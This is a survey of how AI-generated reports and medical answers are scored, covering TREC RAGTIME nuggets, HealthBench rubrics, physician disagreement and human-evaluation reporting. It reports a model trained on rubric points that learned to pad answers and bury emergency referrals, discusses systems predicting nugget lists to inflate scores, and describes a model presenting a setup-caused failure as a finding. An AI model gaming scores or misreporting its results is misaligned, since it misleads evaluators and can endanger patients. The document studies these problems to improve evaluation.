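Other TREC tracks give credit for a fact only if the report cites a source for it. NeuCLIR, a track on searching documents in several languages, tried this in 2024 with reports based on Chinese, Persian and Russian news. Its successor, RAGTIME, began in 2025 with about a million news articles in each of four languages: Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Both tracks follow a design called ARGUE, in which a nugget is a question with its acceptable answers.

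Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, explain how assessors prepared nuggets and used them to judge reports. The assessors first marked useful passages in documents that the systems had found or cited, and wrote down the important facts in English. An assessor then decided which broad questions a good report should answer, selected the facts that answer them, and turned those facts into nuggets, which are more specific questions with answers. Finally, assessors checked which of these questions each report answered, and whether the documents it cited supported its sentences.

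Each request describes who wants the report and why. In one, an archaeologist leading an expedition wants to know about theories of how the Incas built Machu Picchu. Eleven of the problem statements came with two different readers, because a fact that one reader needs may be unimportant to another. The RAG track's short questions from 2024 had no such description, so assessors had to decide what was vital without knowing who was asking.

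These are the main differences between the two tracks' rules in 2025:

| | RAG track | RAGTIME |
|---|---|---|
| Form of a nugget | A statement | A question with acceptable answers |
| Main score for content | Share of vital nuggets that the report fully contains | Share of all nuggets that the report covers |
| Does a nugget need a citation? | No, a separate score covers citations | Yes |
| Citations that count | The first one in each sentence | Every one in the sentence |
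| A citation that supports part of the sentence | Half credit in the citation score | No credit |
| Maximum length | 400 words | 2,000 or 10,000 characters |

Suppose a report includes a vital nugget, that a city council rejected the budget in May, in a sentence that cites two articles. The first article confirms all of it, and the second confirms the rejection but gives no date. In the RAG track, the report gets credit for the nugget, and the sentence gets full credit for its citation because only the first article counts. In RAGTIME, the second article makes the whole sentence unsupported, so the report gets no credit for the nugget. It would get that credit if the system deleted the second citation.

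RAGTIME's rule is harsh on careful writers who add a partly relevant source. The reason for the rule is that when an article supports only part of a sentence, the assessors' verdicts don't record which part, so Lawrie and colleagues can't tell whether the article supports the nugget.

Scores also depend on the number of nuggets. In a trial run before the main task, language models wrote the nuggets from passages that assessors had marked, averaging 146 questions per request. In the main task, assessors wrote an average of 16. A report that answered 12 questions would score 0.75 on a list of 16 and 0.08 on a list of 146. No report of 2,000 characters could answer 146 separate questions, so a low score on the longer list would reflect the length of the list more than the quality of the report.

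### How well a model applies RAGTIME's rules

Lawrie and colleagues also scored the shorter reports with Auto-ARGUE, a program in which a Llama 3 model applies the same rules to the assessors' nuggets. Its scores were much higher than the assessors'. For one of the organizers' own systems, nugget coverage was 0.227 according to the assessors and 0.498 according to Auto-ARGUE. The assessors' and Auto-ARGUE's rankings of the systems had a tau of 0.549 for coverage and 0.622 for an F1 score that combined coverage with the share of supported sentences. Both figures are well below the 0.887 for the RAG track in 2024, even though people had written the nuggets here and the program only applied them.

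The citation rule is a likely reason for some of this disagreement. Take one system from the company GenAIus and one from a Johns Hopkins University center:

| | Nugget coverage, assessors | Nugget coverage, Auto-ARGUE | Supported sentences, assessors | Supported sentences, Auto-ARGUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAIus (genaius-question) | 0.124 | 0.478 | 27% | 65% |
| Johns Hopkins (cru-ablR-PlaidX) | 0.178 | 0.347 | 64% | 93% |

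Auto-ARGUE ranks the GenAIus system clearly ahead on coverage, but the assessors ranked it behind. They rejected the citations for almost three-quarters of its sentences, so any nuggets in those sentences did not count. A judge that is too lenient about citations changes both the citation score and the content score in RAGTIME, but only the citation score in the RAG track.

Some of the judgments behind the assessors' scores came from GPT-5 Mini, however, because an error in distributing the work meant that assessors never saw 7,961 of the 25,032 pairs of sentences and cited documents. When Lawrie and colleagues counted all of these pairs as unsupported, the ranking by coverage barely changed (tau of 0.998), so GPT-5 Mini was evidently strict. Counting them all as supported changed the ranking noticeably (0.818). If assessors would have accepted many of those citations, the published ranking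 could be wrong for some systems, and Auto-ARGUE could agree with people better or worse than the published figures suggest.

### What a system gains by predicting the nuggets

If a system can predict the nugget list used to grade its report, it can write the report to match. Prediction is easier when a model writes the list. For example, the prompts for AutoNuggetizer are public, so a team could run them on the passages its system finds and have the system include every predicted nugget.

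The question about African rulers illustrates the possible gain. GPT-4o's 15 nuggets total about 100 words, so a 400-word report could state all of them and have about 300 words left. Its strict vital score on that list would rise from 4/9 to 9/9. On the assessor's list, the same report would contain two of the six vital nuggets, the sale of slaves to European traders and the transport of captives to coastal forts. A lenient reader might accept two more, about alliances with Europeans and the rulers' role in the scale of the trade. Its score on this list would rise from 1/6 to between 2/6 and 4/6.

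Some of the gain in this example is real, since the new report contains more of what the assessor wanted. But a perfect automatic score would greatly exaggerate the improvement. Few systems would predict a list this accurately, because they may find different passages or use a different model. The risk is greatest when one model writes the answer, the nuggets and the verdicts, as GPT-4o did in the original example.

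Predicting what a reader needs is also a legitimate part of writing a report. Lawrie and colleagues plan to measure this ability directly in RAGTIME's 2026 edition, where systems can submit a list of questions that a report should answer and assessors compare the list with their own nuggets. If systems do well on that task and badly on the reports, they can predict what a report should cover but can't find or support the information. For the automatic scores, the obvious precautions are to keep the nuggets secret until teams have submitted their reports and to have people write or edit at least some of the nuggets.

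### Other ways to decide what a report should contain

Newer benchmarks outside TREC get their lists of facts from different places. T2R-bench, which asks models to write reports about data in tables, uses key points drawn from three model-written reports. This takes little work, and a point that several models make is often an obvious one to include. But a report can't earn credit for a good point that all three models missed, and a mistake they share could end up in the list unless a reviewer catches it.

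DeepSynth-Eval takes its checklists from published research surveys, and the experts who wrote those surveys each chose how to divide the field. One might group studies by method and another by application. A checklist based on one grouping is valid only if the prompt tells the system to use that grouping. Specifying the structure makes the scores fairer, but the benchmark then doesn't test whether a system can find a good structure by itself.

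MM-ReportBench compares reports with curated reference reports and uses two judges. With a single judge, scores were 8 to 12 points higher.

CompareDR compares two reports on merit. It needs no list of required facts, so a report can get credit for a useful fact that nobody expected. But the result depends on the other report, so a system that wins 70% of its comparisons against weak opponents may be worse than one that wins 50% against strong ones.

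An invented example shows how far these approaches could disagree about a single report. The report states eight true facts, numbered 1 to 8, and gives a fully supporting citation for each except fact 8.

| What counts as correct | Facts on the list | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vital nuggets (RAG track) | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 | 4/5 = 80% |
| The same nuggets, with citations (RAGTIME) | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 | 3/5 = 60% |
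| Key points from three model-written reports (T2R-bench) | 1 to 7, 10 | 7/8 = 88% |
| Checklist from a published survey (DeepSynth-Eval) | 1, 2, 8 to 15 | 3/10 = 30% |

If MM-ReportBench's two judges gave this report 60 points, one judge alone might give it about 70. CompareDR couldn't score it without another report to compare it with. Real lists may overlap more than these do. The report does best on the list drawn from other models' reports, as one would expect if a similar model wrote it. It does worst on the survey's checklist, which covers more than a short report can.

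### Whether an employer would accept the work

Even a report that contains every fact on a list may be too poor to use. The research group Epoch AI tests for this by grading models' work against the standard it applies to its own employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score for each task is the share of rubric items that the output meets. A score of 100% means Epoch would be willing to let the model take over the task.

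Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in that round. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them. They also warn that the models may have met the easier rubric items. A model that meets 65% of the items may therefore have much more than a third of the difficult work left.

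One of their examples shows an error that a list of facts could easily miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The number was correct, so a grader who only checked for the main results might have given the report credit. A researcher at Epoch could see that the setup had caused the failures and the conclusion was wrong.

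Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let them grade such tasks alone.

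The index and the hand grading measure different things, so the 17-point gap doesn't show that the index is wrong. Epoch's rubrics reflect the preferences of one employer, and some of its tasks, such as designing graphics, have little to do with reports. The task set is also small. With 11 tasks, as in October, one task can change a model's average by up to 9 points, so very different results on two tasks could produce a 17-point gap.

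## Medical answers: criteria written by physicians in HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer health questions from patients and clinicians. GPT-4.1 grades each response against a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation, rather than against a reference answer. According to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a study of the benchmark's mental-health conversations, HealthBench has become the core of the health testing that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta report.

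*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Most of the criteria are specific to one conversation. HealthBench also has 34 "consensus criteria" that apply to many conversations and cover general matters, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear.

### How HealthBench adds up points

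Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe what a good answer does, and negative ones describe mistakes. The score is

score = points of all criteria met / sum of all positive points

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) scores an example answer to a clinician whose patient with hemophilia has a joint bleed that won't stop and blood pressure that is falling despite treatment. The answer recommends fluids and more clotting factor but doesn't tell the clinician to call for help. The last two columns of the table show what it would score with one added sentence.

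| Criterion | Points | Original answer | Call for help at the end | Call for help at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Mentions fluids | +7 | Met | Met | Met |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | Not met | Not met | Not met |
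| Score | | −3/25 = −0.12 | 7/25 = 0.28 | 17/25 = 0.68 |

The call for help has such a large effect because two criteria cover it. The physicians may have wanted this, since the patient could die without the call.

Ravichandran and colleagues change a negative score to 0, so the original answer gets 0. Averaging this with a second conversation's score of 0.68 gives 0.34. Keeping the negative score and changing only a negative final average to 0 would give 0.28 from the same verdicts. A "HealthBench score" can also refer to either the whole benchmark or HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 conversations on which models did especially badly.

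### How often physicians disagree

OpenAI also had physicians judge whether models' answers met the consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. At least two physicians judged each pair, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians would agree on about 65% of the pairs by chance. Kappa is therefore a little under 0.4, close to the 0.41 for the experts who compared research reports.

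Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated where the variation in the verdicts comes from. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, because answers meet some criteria more often than others. The physician accounts for only 2.4%, so differences in physicians' strictness are a minor problem. Neither explains the remaining 81.8%.

That last figure, the left-over share, combines disagreement with real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't, because the statistical model has no separate term for the answer. A rough calculation separates the two. With yes-or-no verdicts, the variance due to disagreement about the same case is half the share of rater pairs that disagree, or about 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 60% of it, and differences between cases make up the rest.

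Most of the features that Borgohain and Mariathas tested did little to predict which cases the physicians would disagree on. The criterion explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, depending on the method. No two medical specialties differed significantly. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

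Missing information mattered more. For some of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded what kind of uncertainty was present:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases disputed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a dispute are 0.39 (0.280/0.720) when context is missing or the wording is ambiguous, and 0.15 (0.132/0.868) when nothing is uncertain, which gives the odds ratio of 2.55. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect, perhaps because physicians can agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unclear. But if a user leaves out their age or their other medicines, one physician may want the answer to ask about them while another accepts general advice.

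Benchmark authors could therefore reduce disagreement by adding the missing details to the conversations. But filling every gap would make the test less realistic, because real users often leave such details out, and one of HealthBench's seven themes tests whether a model asks for them. Adding the details might also reduce disagreement less than the odds ratio suggests, because conversations with missing context may come with criteria that are harder to judge. The kind of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

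### What better guidelines could fix

These results suggest that rewriting a few bad criteria would not help much, because disagreement is spread across nearly all the criteria. Better annotation guidelines could still help. If all 34 criteria were equally vague, the choice of criterion would explain none of the disagreement, but clearer wording could reduce it for all of them. The analysis also covers only the general consensus criteria, and physicians may agree more often about a criterion that names a particular drug or test.

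The number of raters is a more serious limit. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of cases, so nearly every disagreement is a tie, and we can't tell which verdict most physicians would share. No physician judged the same case twice, so some of the disagreement could come from physicians who would change their own verdict on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia (abnormal cells) only 53% of the time. Guidelines can't remove that inconsistency entirely, but averaging over more raters would reduce its effect.

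### Flaws in the criteria

Physicians can write medically correct criteria that still make a poor measuring tool. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine flaws in a scheme they call RIFT:

- subjective wording
- claims that the judge has no means of checking
- several requirements in one criterion
- missing requirements
- criteria that test the wrong thing
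- requirements that are too rigid
- duplicate criteria
- criteria that a system can satisfy without giving a better answer
- weights that don't match importance

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) used five language models to check HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's newer benchmark of 525 clinician conversations with 1,135 criteria, for the flaws in an earlier, eight-item version of this list. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of the criteria as containing several requirements and 65.4% as too rigid or testing the wrong thing. But the models disagreed widely. The share of criteria they flagged as containing several requirements ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the average pairwise kappa for each flaw was between 0.08 and 0.30.

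The high figure for rigid or misdirected criteria is especially doubtful. Aich and colleagues inserted known flaws into 480 rubrics, mixed in 60 clean ones and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to identify the flaw in each. It was right 56.7% of the time overall, but only a third of the time when it answered that a rubric tested the wrong thing. It recognized 18% of the clean rubrics. A different model may do better, but a single model's count of flaws is not an adequate measure of rubric quality.

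### Splitting criteria with several parts

Dixit and Hosseini also measured how much one of these flaws changes scores. HealthBench Professional marks many of its bundled criteria with the phrases "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". They split each of these into separate criteria and divided the points equally. The same judge then regraded the same answers. For a 6-point criterion with three parts, the arithmetic is:

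| Criterion | Parts met | Points when whole | Points when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| All of three | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Penalty for at least one of three | 1 | −6 | −2 |

Splitting should therefore lower scores for "at least one of" criteria and raise them for "all of" criteria, and it did. In conversations with an "at least one of" criterion, scores fell by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100, with the largest drop when GPT-5.4 was the judge. In conversations with an "all of" criterion, scores rose by 18.9 points. The changes were smaller over the whole benchmark because many conversations had neither kind. Splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered the overall score by 3.1 to 6.0 points, and splitting "all of" criteria raised it by 2.7. If the judge had become stricter or more lenient overall, both changes would have been in the same direction.

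Splitting a bundled criterion has the opposite effect when the criterion is a penalty. MentalHealthBench has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages, and 53% of its "at least one of" criteria are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. Splitting all the bundles in MentalHealthBench raised scores by up to 1.8 points, although one system's score under one judge hardly changed. On LiveMedBench, which has 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria, splitting changed scores by less than one point. That result is less certain because LiveMedBench doesn't mark its bundles with set phrases, so a program had to find them. Two models checked a sample of the resulting splits, and one accepted only 27% of them while the other accepted 73%.

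The size of the shift, then, depends on the benchmark. The ranking of systems was much more stable. Dixit and Hosseini split all the bundles in HealthBench Professional and compared six systems under two judges, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.3 Flash:

| System | Qwen judge, original | Qwen judge, split | GLM judge, original | GLM judge, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.2 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
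| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53.3 | 51.2 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.5 | 44.6 | 47.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 45.6 | 43.2 | 48.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.5 | 40.8 | 46.1 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.5 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 39.9 |

Under either judge, the six systems rank in the same order before and after splitting. The order differs between judges, with GLM-5.2 ahead of Qwen3.8 27B under the Qwen judge and behind it under the GLM judge. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh system, which had answers to fewer conversations, splitting reversed the order of two systems under the GLM judge that were only 0.3 points apart.

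Dixit and Hosseini advise benchmark authors to write bundled requirements as separate items. That makes sense when each part adds something to the answer. But if a criterion asks for at least one of three suitable painkillers, an answer that recommends one fully meets the patient's need, yet it would lose two-thirds of the points if the criterion were split. As Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge, only clinicians can decide whether the bundled or the split version better reflects the quality of an answer.

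### When points make up for a missed emergency

Another drawback of separate criteria is that, if a rubric simply adds up points, an answer can miss the most important one and make up the loss with several minor ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to earn as many rubric points as possible on medical questions, and the model learned to exploit this weakness. Its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria, which the training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

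The trained model's answers were four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that conversation, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Shortening the answers hardly helped. When the researchers grouped the same criteria without rewording them, and counted a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the model recovered about a third of the loss. An LLM judge produced these scores, and deliberate training on a rubric is an extreme case. But a developer who repeatedly chooses the version of a system that scores highest on HealthBench would push it in the same direction.

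Some evaluations now deduct points for long answers on HealthBench. That discourages padding, but it also means their scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

### Partial credit under one rule and none under another

Two other benchmarks limit how far minor points can make up for major omissions or errors. ClinConsensus, by Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba, has 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Each case has exactly 30 criteria, all with equal weight, and an answer that meets fewer than ten gets no credit. For an answer that meets *s* criteria,

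credit = max(0, *s* − 9) / 21

An answer that meets nine criteria gets 0, one that meets ten gets 1/21, or 0.05, and one that meets all 30 gets 1.

Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at ten criteria because physicians' own answers to 285 of the cases met an average of 10.19 when other physicians graded them. But the median was nine, so at least half of those answers would get no credit. An answer that misses the threshold is therefore not necessarily worse than a typical physician's, and may only be too short to meet ten criteria.

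The 11 systems that Zheng and colleagues tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but their average credit was 17.8% to 32.9%. The systems ranked in the same order on both measures. The scores are low partly because the team had dropped cases on which three leading models scored above 50%.

For *GAPS*, a lung cancer benchmark, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built an automated agent that searches a US clinical guideline and the studies behind it, then writes the criteria. Positive criteria are "must-have", "should-have" or "nice-to-have", and negative ones describe errors of increasing severity. The score is the weight of the positive criteria an answer meets, minus the penalties for its errors, all divided by the total positive weight. A critical error, such as recommending a drug that the patient must not take, reduces the score to 0 no matter what else the answer contains.

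To see how much scores can differ under the three rules, suppose a case has 30 positive criteria worth 5 points each, and HealthBench's rule deducts 10 points for recommending a dangerous drug.

| Answer | HealthBench's rule | ClinConsensus's rule | GAPS's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets 9 criteria, no errors | 45/150 = 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Meets 15 criteria, no errors | 75/150 = 0.50 | 6/21 = 0.29 | 0.50 |
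| Meets 24 criteria, recommends the dangerous drug | 110/150 = 0.73 | 15/21 = 0.71 | 0 |

The first answer gets partial credit under two of the rules and nothing under ClinConsensus's. The third answer ranks first under HealthBench's and ClinConsensus's rules and last under GAPS's. A hospital that wants to exclude dangerous systems would probably prefer GAPS's rule. However, a single false alarm by the judge can erase an otherwise good score, so the rule needs a judge that rarely makes that mistake.

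Chen and colleagues argue that rubrics based on guidelines are less subjective than those physicians write by hand, because every criterion can be traced to published evidence. Guidelines settle many facts, but the agent still decides which ones an answer must include and which are merely nice to have, and the weights depend on that decision. Guidelines also differ between countries. ClinConsensus's general criteria prioritize Chinese guidelines, so the same treatment could score differently on ClinConsensus and GAPS. The published part of GAPS has only 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, and it covers a single disease.

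### How the judge affects agreement with physicians

These benchmarks usually measure agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A judge that answered "met" every time would agree with 77% of the HealthBench physicians' verdicts, but its macro-F1 would be about 0.44.

| Benchmark | Judge | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | Individual physicians | Macro-F1 of 0.71 |
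| ClinConsensus | GPT-5.1 | Two groups of physicians | Macro-F1 of 0.78 and 0.74 |
| ClinConsensus | Qwen3-8B | The same two groups | Macro-F1 of 0.78 and 0.77 |
| ClinConsensus | Qwen3-8B, trained on physicians' verdicts | The same two groups | Macro-F1 of 0.84 and 0.81 |
| GAPS | Majority vote of three models | Consensus of five clinicians | 90% agreement, kappa of 0.77 |

A reader can't use this table to rank judges across benchmarks, because a consensus of five clinicians is more stable than one physician's opinion, and a criterion that names a dose is easier to check than one about clear communication. Within HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but this is only limited reassurance because the physicians often disagreed.

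The three ClinConsensus judges are directly comparable because they judged the same answers. The trained Qwen3-8B agreed with each of the two groups of physicians better than the groups usually agreed with each other (average macro-F1 of 0.77). It was trained on physicians' verdicts on other systems' answers, apparently to the same cases, so it may do worse on new cases.

GPT-5.1 was much stricter than the physicians, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The threshold magnifies this difference. For example, an answer gets a credit of 0.29 if physicians mark 15 criteria as met, but 0.10 if a stricter judge accepts only 11 of them. Zheng and colleagues describe the resulting scores as conservative. The scores are also poorly suited to comparing systems with the physicians whose answers set the threshold, because physicians' verdicts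 determined where it lies, while GPT-5.1's verdicts determine whether a system reaches it.

The choice of judge also affected the ranking. When Zheng and colleagues ranked the 11 systems by the share of criteria met, the rankings under GPT-5.1 and the trained judge had a Kendall's tau of 0.64, which means that about 10 of the 55 pairs of systems were in a different order. In both this study and Dixit and Hosseini's, changing the judge reordered systems whose ranks had stayed the same when the method of calculating scores changed.

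### Errors that no criterion mentions

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous error if no criterion covers it. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. OpenAI's o3 model answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. A second model then inserted one error into each answer without changing the rest, such as a wrong dose, a made-up study or a missed reason not to give a drug. The benchmark's own judge scored both versions against its rubric.

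Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, checked a sample of 117 pairs. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet on all three benchmarks, the most common result was that both versions got the same score.

Farrow and colleagues summarize the results as the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect rubric and judge would give 1. HealthBench did best, with 0.599, so the share of pairs in which the original scored higher was only about 20 percentage points larger than the share in which the version with the error did. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, possibly because it has about two criteria per conversation, while HealthBench has about 11.

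Results on HealthBench varied widely by type of error, and the original scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 types. Rubrics often covered errors that their writers could anticipate, such as telling a patient with a serious condition to wait. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that affected scores least, although the reviewers strongly agreed that these could change a patient's care. For instance, a rubric might include a criterion for recommending the right drug without giving the correct dose.

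Criteria written for one question did better than general ones (0.61 to 0.54), but only if they covered the fact altered by the inserted error. Farrow and colleagues also regraded about 2,000 HealthBench pairs with two other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, and ties were still the most common result. A better judge alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The inserted errors may not match the ones that systems make in practice, and nobody checked that the original answers were free of errors. Even so, a system that often gets doses wrong could rank above a safer one if no criterion checks the doses.

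One remedy is to add a criterion for each known type of error. On part of HealthBench, the added criteria detected 90.6% of the made-up evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But they also led the judge model to reject real studies, especially ones published after its training data ended.

Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim in an answer against search results. They used 380 pairs in which the rubrics had given the original answer and the version with an inserted error the same score. The program picked out the inserted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of the pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught roughly three-quarters of the errors that the rubrics had missed. But it also found unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Without a clinician's review, it isn't clear how many of those claims were real errors.

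## Human ratings: what papers say about how outputs were judged

Researchers depend on human ratings even when a formula or an LLM judge does the scoring, because they test those tools by comparing their scores with human ratings. For example, they judge a radiology metric by how closely it tracks radiologists' error counts. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that researchers can't tell how reliable a metric is unless they know how reliable the human ratings are.

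A metric may correlate strongly with fluency ratings in one paper and weakly in another because it works better on the first paper's texts. The difference could also arise because the first paper's raters judged grammar, while the second's judged whether a text sounded like a person. Readers can rule out the second explanation only if both papers include the question that raters answered.

### One name for several qualities

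Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, read 165 papers with human evaluations from two decades of specialist conferences on text generation. The papers contained 478 evaluations of a single quality criterion (an aspect of a text that raters judge, such as fluency) and used 204 names for these criteria. After comparing the definitions and the questions put to raters, Howcroft and colleagues concluded that the names covered only 71 distinct criteria.

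Howcroft and colleagues found 15 meanings of "fluency", ten of "readability" and eight of "coherence". Some researchers used "fluency" for grammar alone, others for how human a text seemed, and about half of the 15 meanings combined several qualities. They also found 50 evaluations in which one question covered two to four criteria. If raters have to give a single score for how grammatical and readable a text is, each of them decides how much grammar should count.

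Belz, Mille and Howcroft, in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, collected definitions that show the problem in both directions:

| Name of the criterion | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Coherence, for poems | The poem has a thematic structure |
| Coherence, for conversations | The conversation is grammatical and fluent |
| Language naturalness | The text is grammatical and fluent, whether or not it is true |
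| Fluency | The sentence is in proper, grammatical English |
| Grammaticality | The sentence follows the rules of syntax and is legitimate English |

The two kinds of coherence have little in common, but the second is nearly the same as language naturalness. Similarly, four studies used the names "dialogue efficiency", "usefulness", "task completion" and "productivity" for how much a text helps someone complete a task.

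Readers often can't tell what a criterion means. Papers don't give the question raters were asked for 311 of the 478 evaluations, a definition of the criterion for 279, or even its name for 98.

Howcroft and colleagues' counts are rough for the same reason. In a test of their method, even the five annotators who agreed best had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.25 when identifying which criterion an evaluation had measured. (Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works with any number of raters.) They improved their guidelines again after that test. The list of 15 meanings of "fluency" also repeats one combination, so 14 would be more accurate. But the low agreement partly supports their conclusion, because the annotators spent 25 to 30 minutes on each paper and still often disagreed about what its raters had judged.

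### Telling evaluations apart

Belz, Mille and Howcroft proposed a classification that ignores the names. It describes a quality criterion by three properties:

- **Type of quality.** Correctness has an upper limit, such as a text with no grammatical errors. Goodness has no limit, so raters can only say which of two texts is better. A feature, such as being funny, is desirable in some texts and unwelcome in others.
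- **Part of the output.** Raters may judge its form, its content or both.
- **Frame of reference.** Raters may consider the output by itself, compare it with the input, or compare it with something else, such as facts about the world.

Each of the three properties has three possible values, which gives 27 groups. Grammaticality, for example, belongs to the group for correctness of form, judged from the output alone. Liu and colleagues checked summaries for false statements against both the source text and outside sources, and the classification puts these two checks in different groups.

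The other 15 properties describe how a study measures the criterion. Three of them make up the evaluation's mode: whether the judgment is subjective or objective, whether raters see one system's output or several, and whether the study measures the text itself or its effect on something else, such as a reader's performance at a task. The remaining 12 cover the experiment's design, including the number of raters, their instructions and the rating scale. Two studies might both evaluate readability but use different modes, with one measuring reading time and the other collecting ratings from 1 to 5. Their rankings of systems should be similar, though perhaps not identical.

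Two criteria can fall into the same group and still differ, so researchers also need more specific definitions. In *QCET*, Belz, Mille and colleagues admit that the 2020 list of 71 criteria was unwieldy, and report that four years later researchers were still using widely differing names and definitions. They replaced the list with an interactive tool that helps researchers find the standard criterion closest to their own. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) set out the names and definitions in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*. The taxonomy may never be complete, since Yang and colleagues had to add six categories to its 111 when they sorted the criteria from thousands of papers.

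### Seven items out of twenty

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined how much recent papers report about their human evaluations. They started with 9,172 papers from major computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025. They filtered these by keyword and then by a majority vote of three language models, which left 1,891 papers that seemed to use human raters to evaluate longer generated texts. They read a sample of 356 of these by hand, all from 2024 and 2025, and dropped 72 that didn't belong, leaving 284.

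For each paper, they recorded which of 20 items it reported. Four concern the task, nine the way researchers collected the ratings, and seven the analysis. A paper got credit for an item if it gave any information at all, however little. These are the results for 12 of the items:

| Item | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
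| Guidelines for raters | about 50% |
| Reasons for choosing those qualities | about 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How researchers resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Decision of an ethics board | 11% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence | 9% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

The median paper reported seven items. Only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Not every item applies to every study. For instance, a team whose raters settle each verdict by discussion doesn't need to report agreement. Mei and colleagues expect most studies to report 15 or 16 items, about twice the median.

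Without power analyses, nobody showed they had collected enough ratings. A power analysis calculates, before a study begins, how many judgments are needed for a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Suppose raters would prefer system A to system B in 60% of all possible comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 194 comparisons. If the true figure is 55%, it needs about 780. The median sample in Mei and colleagues' papers was 170, which would be slightly too few to detect the 60% preference even if every item were a separate comparison of the same two systems.

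The median number of raters per study was three, and among papers with more than one rater, only 51% reported how well the raters agreed. Of the papers that described their raters, half used people described as domain experts, 31% used students, and 13% used the papers' own authors.

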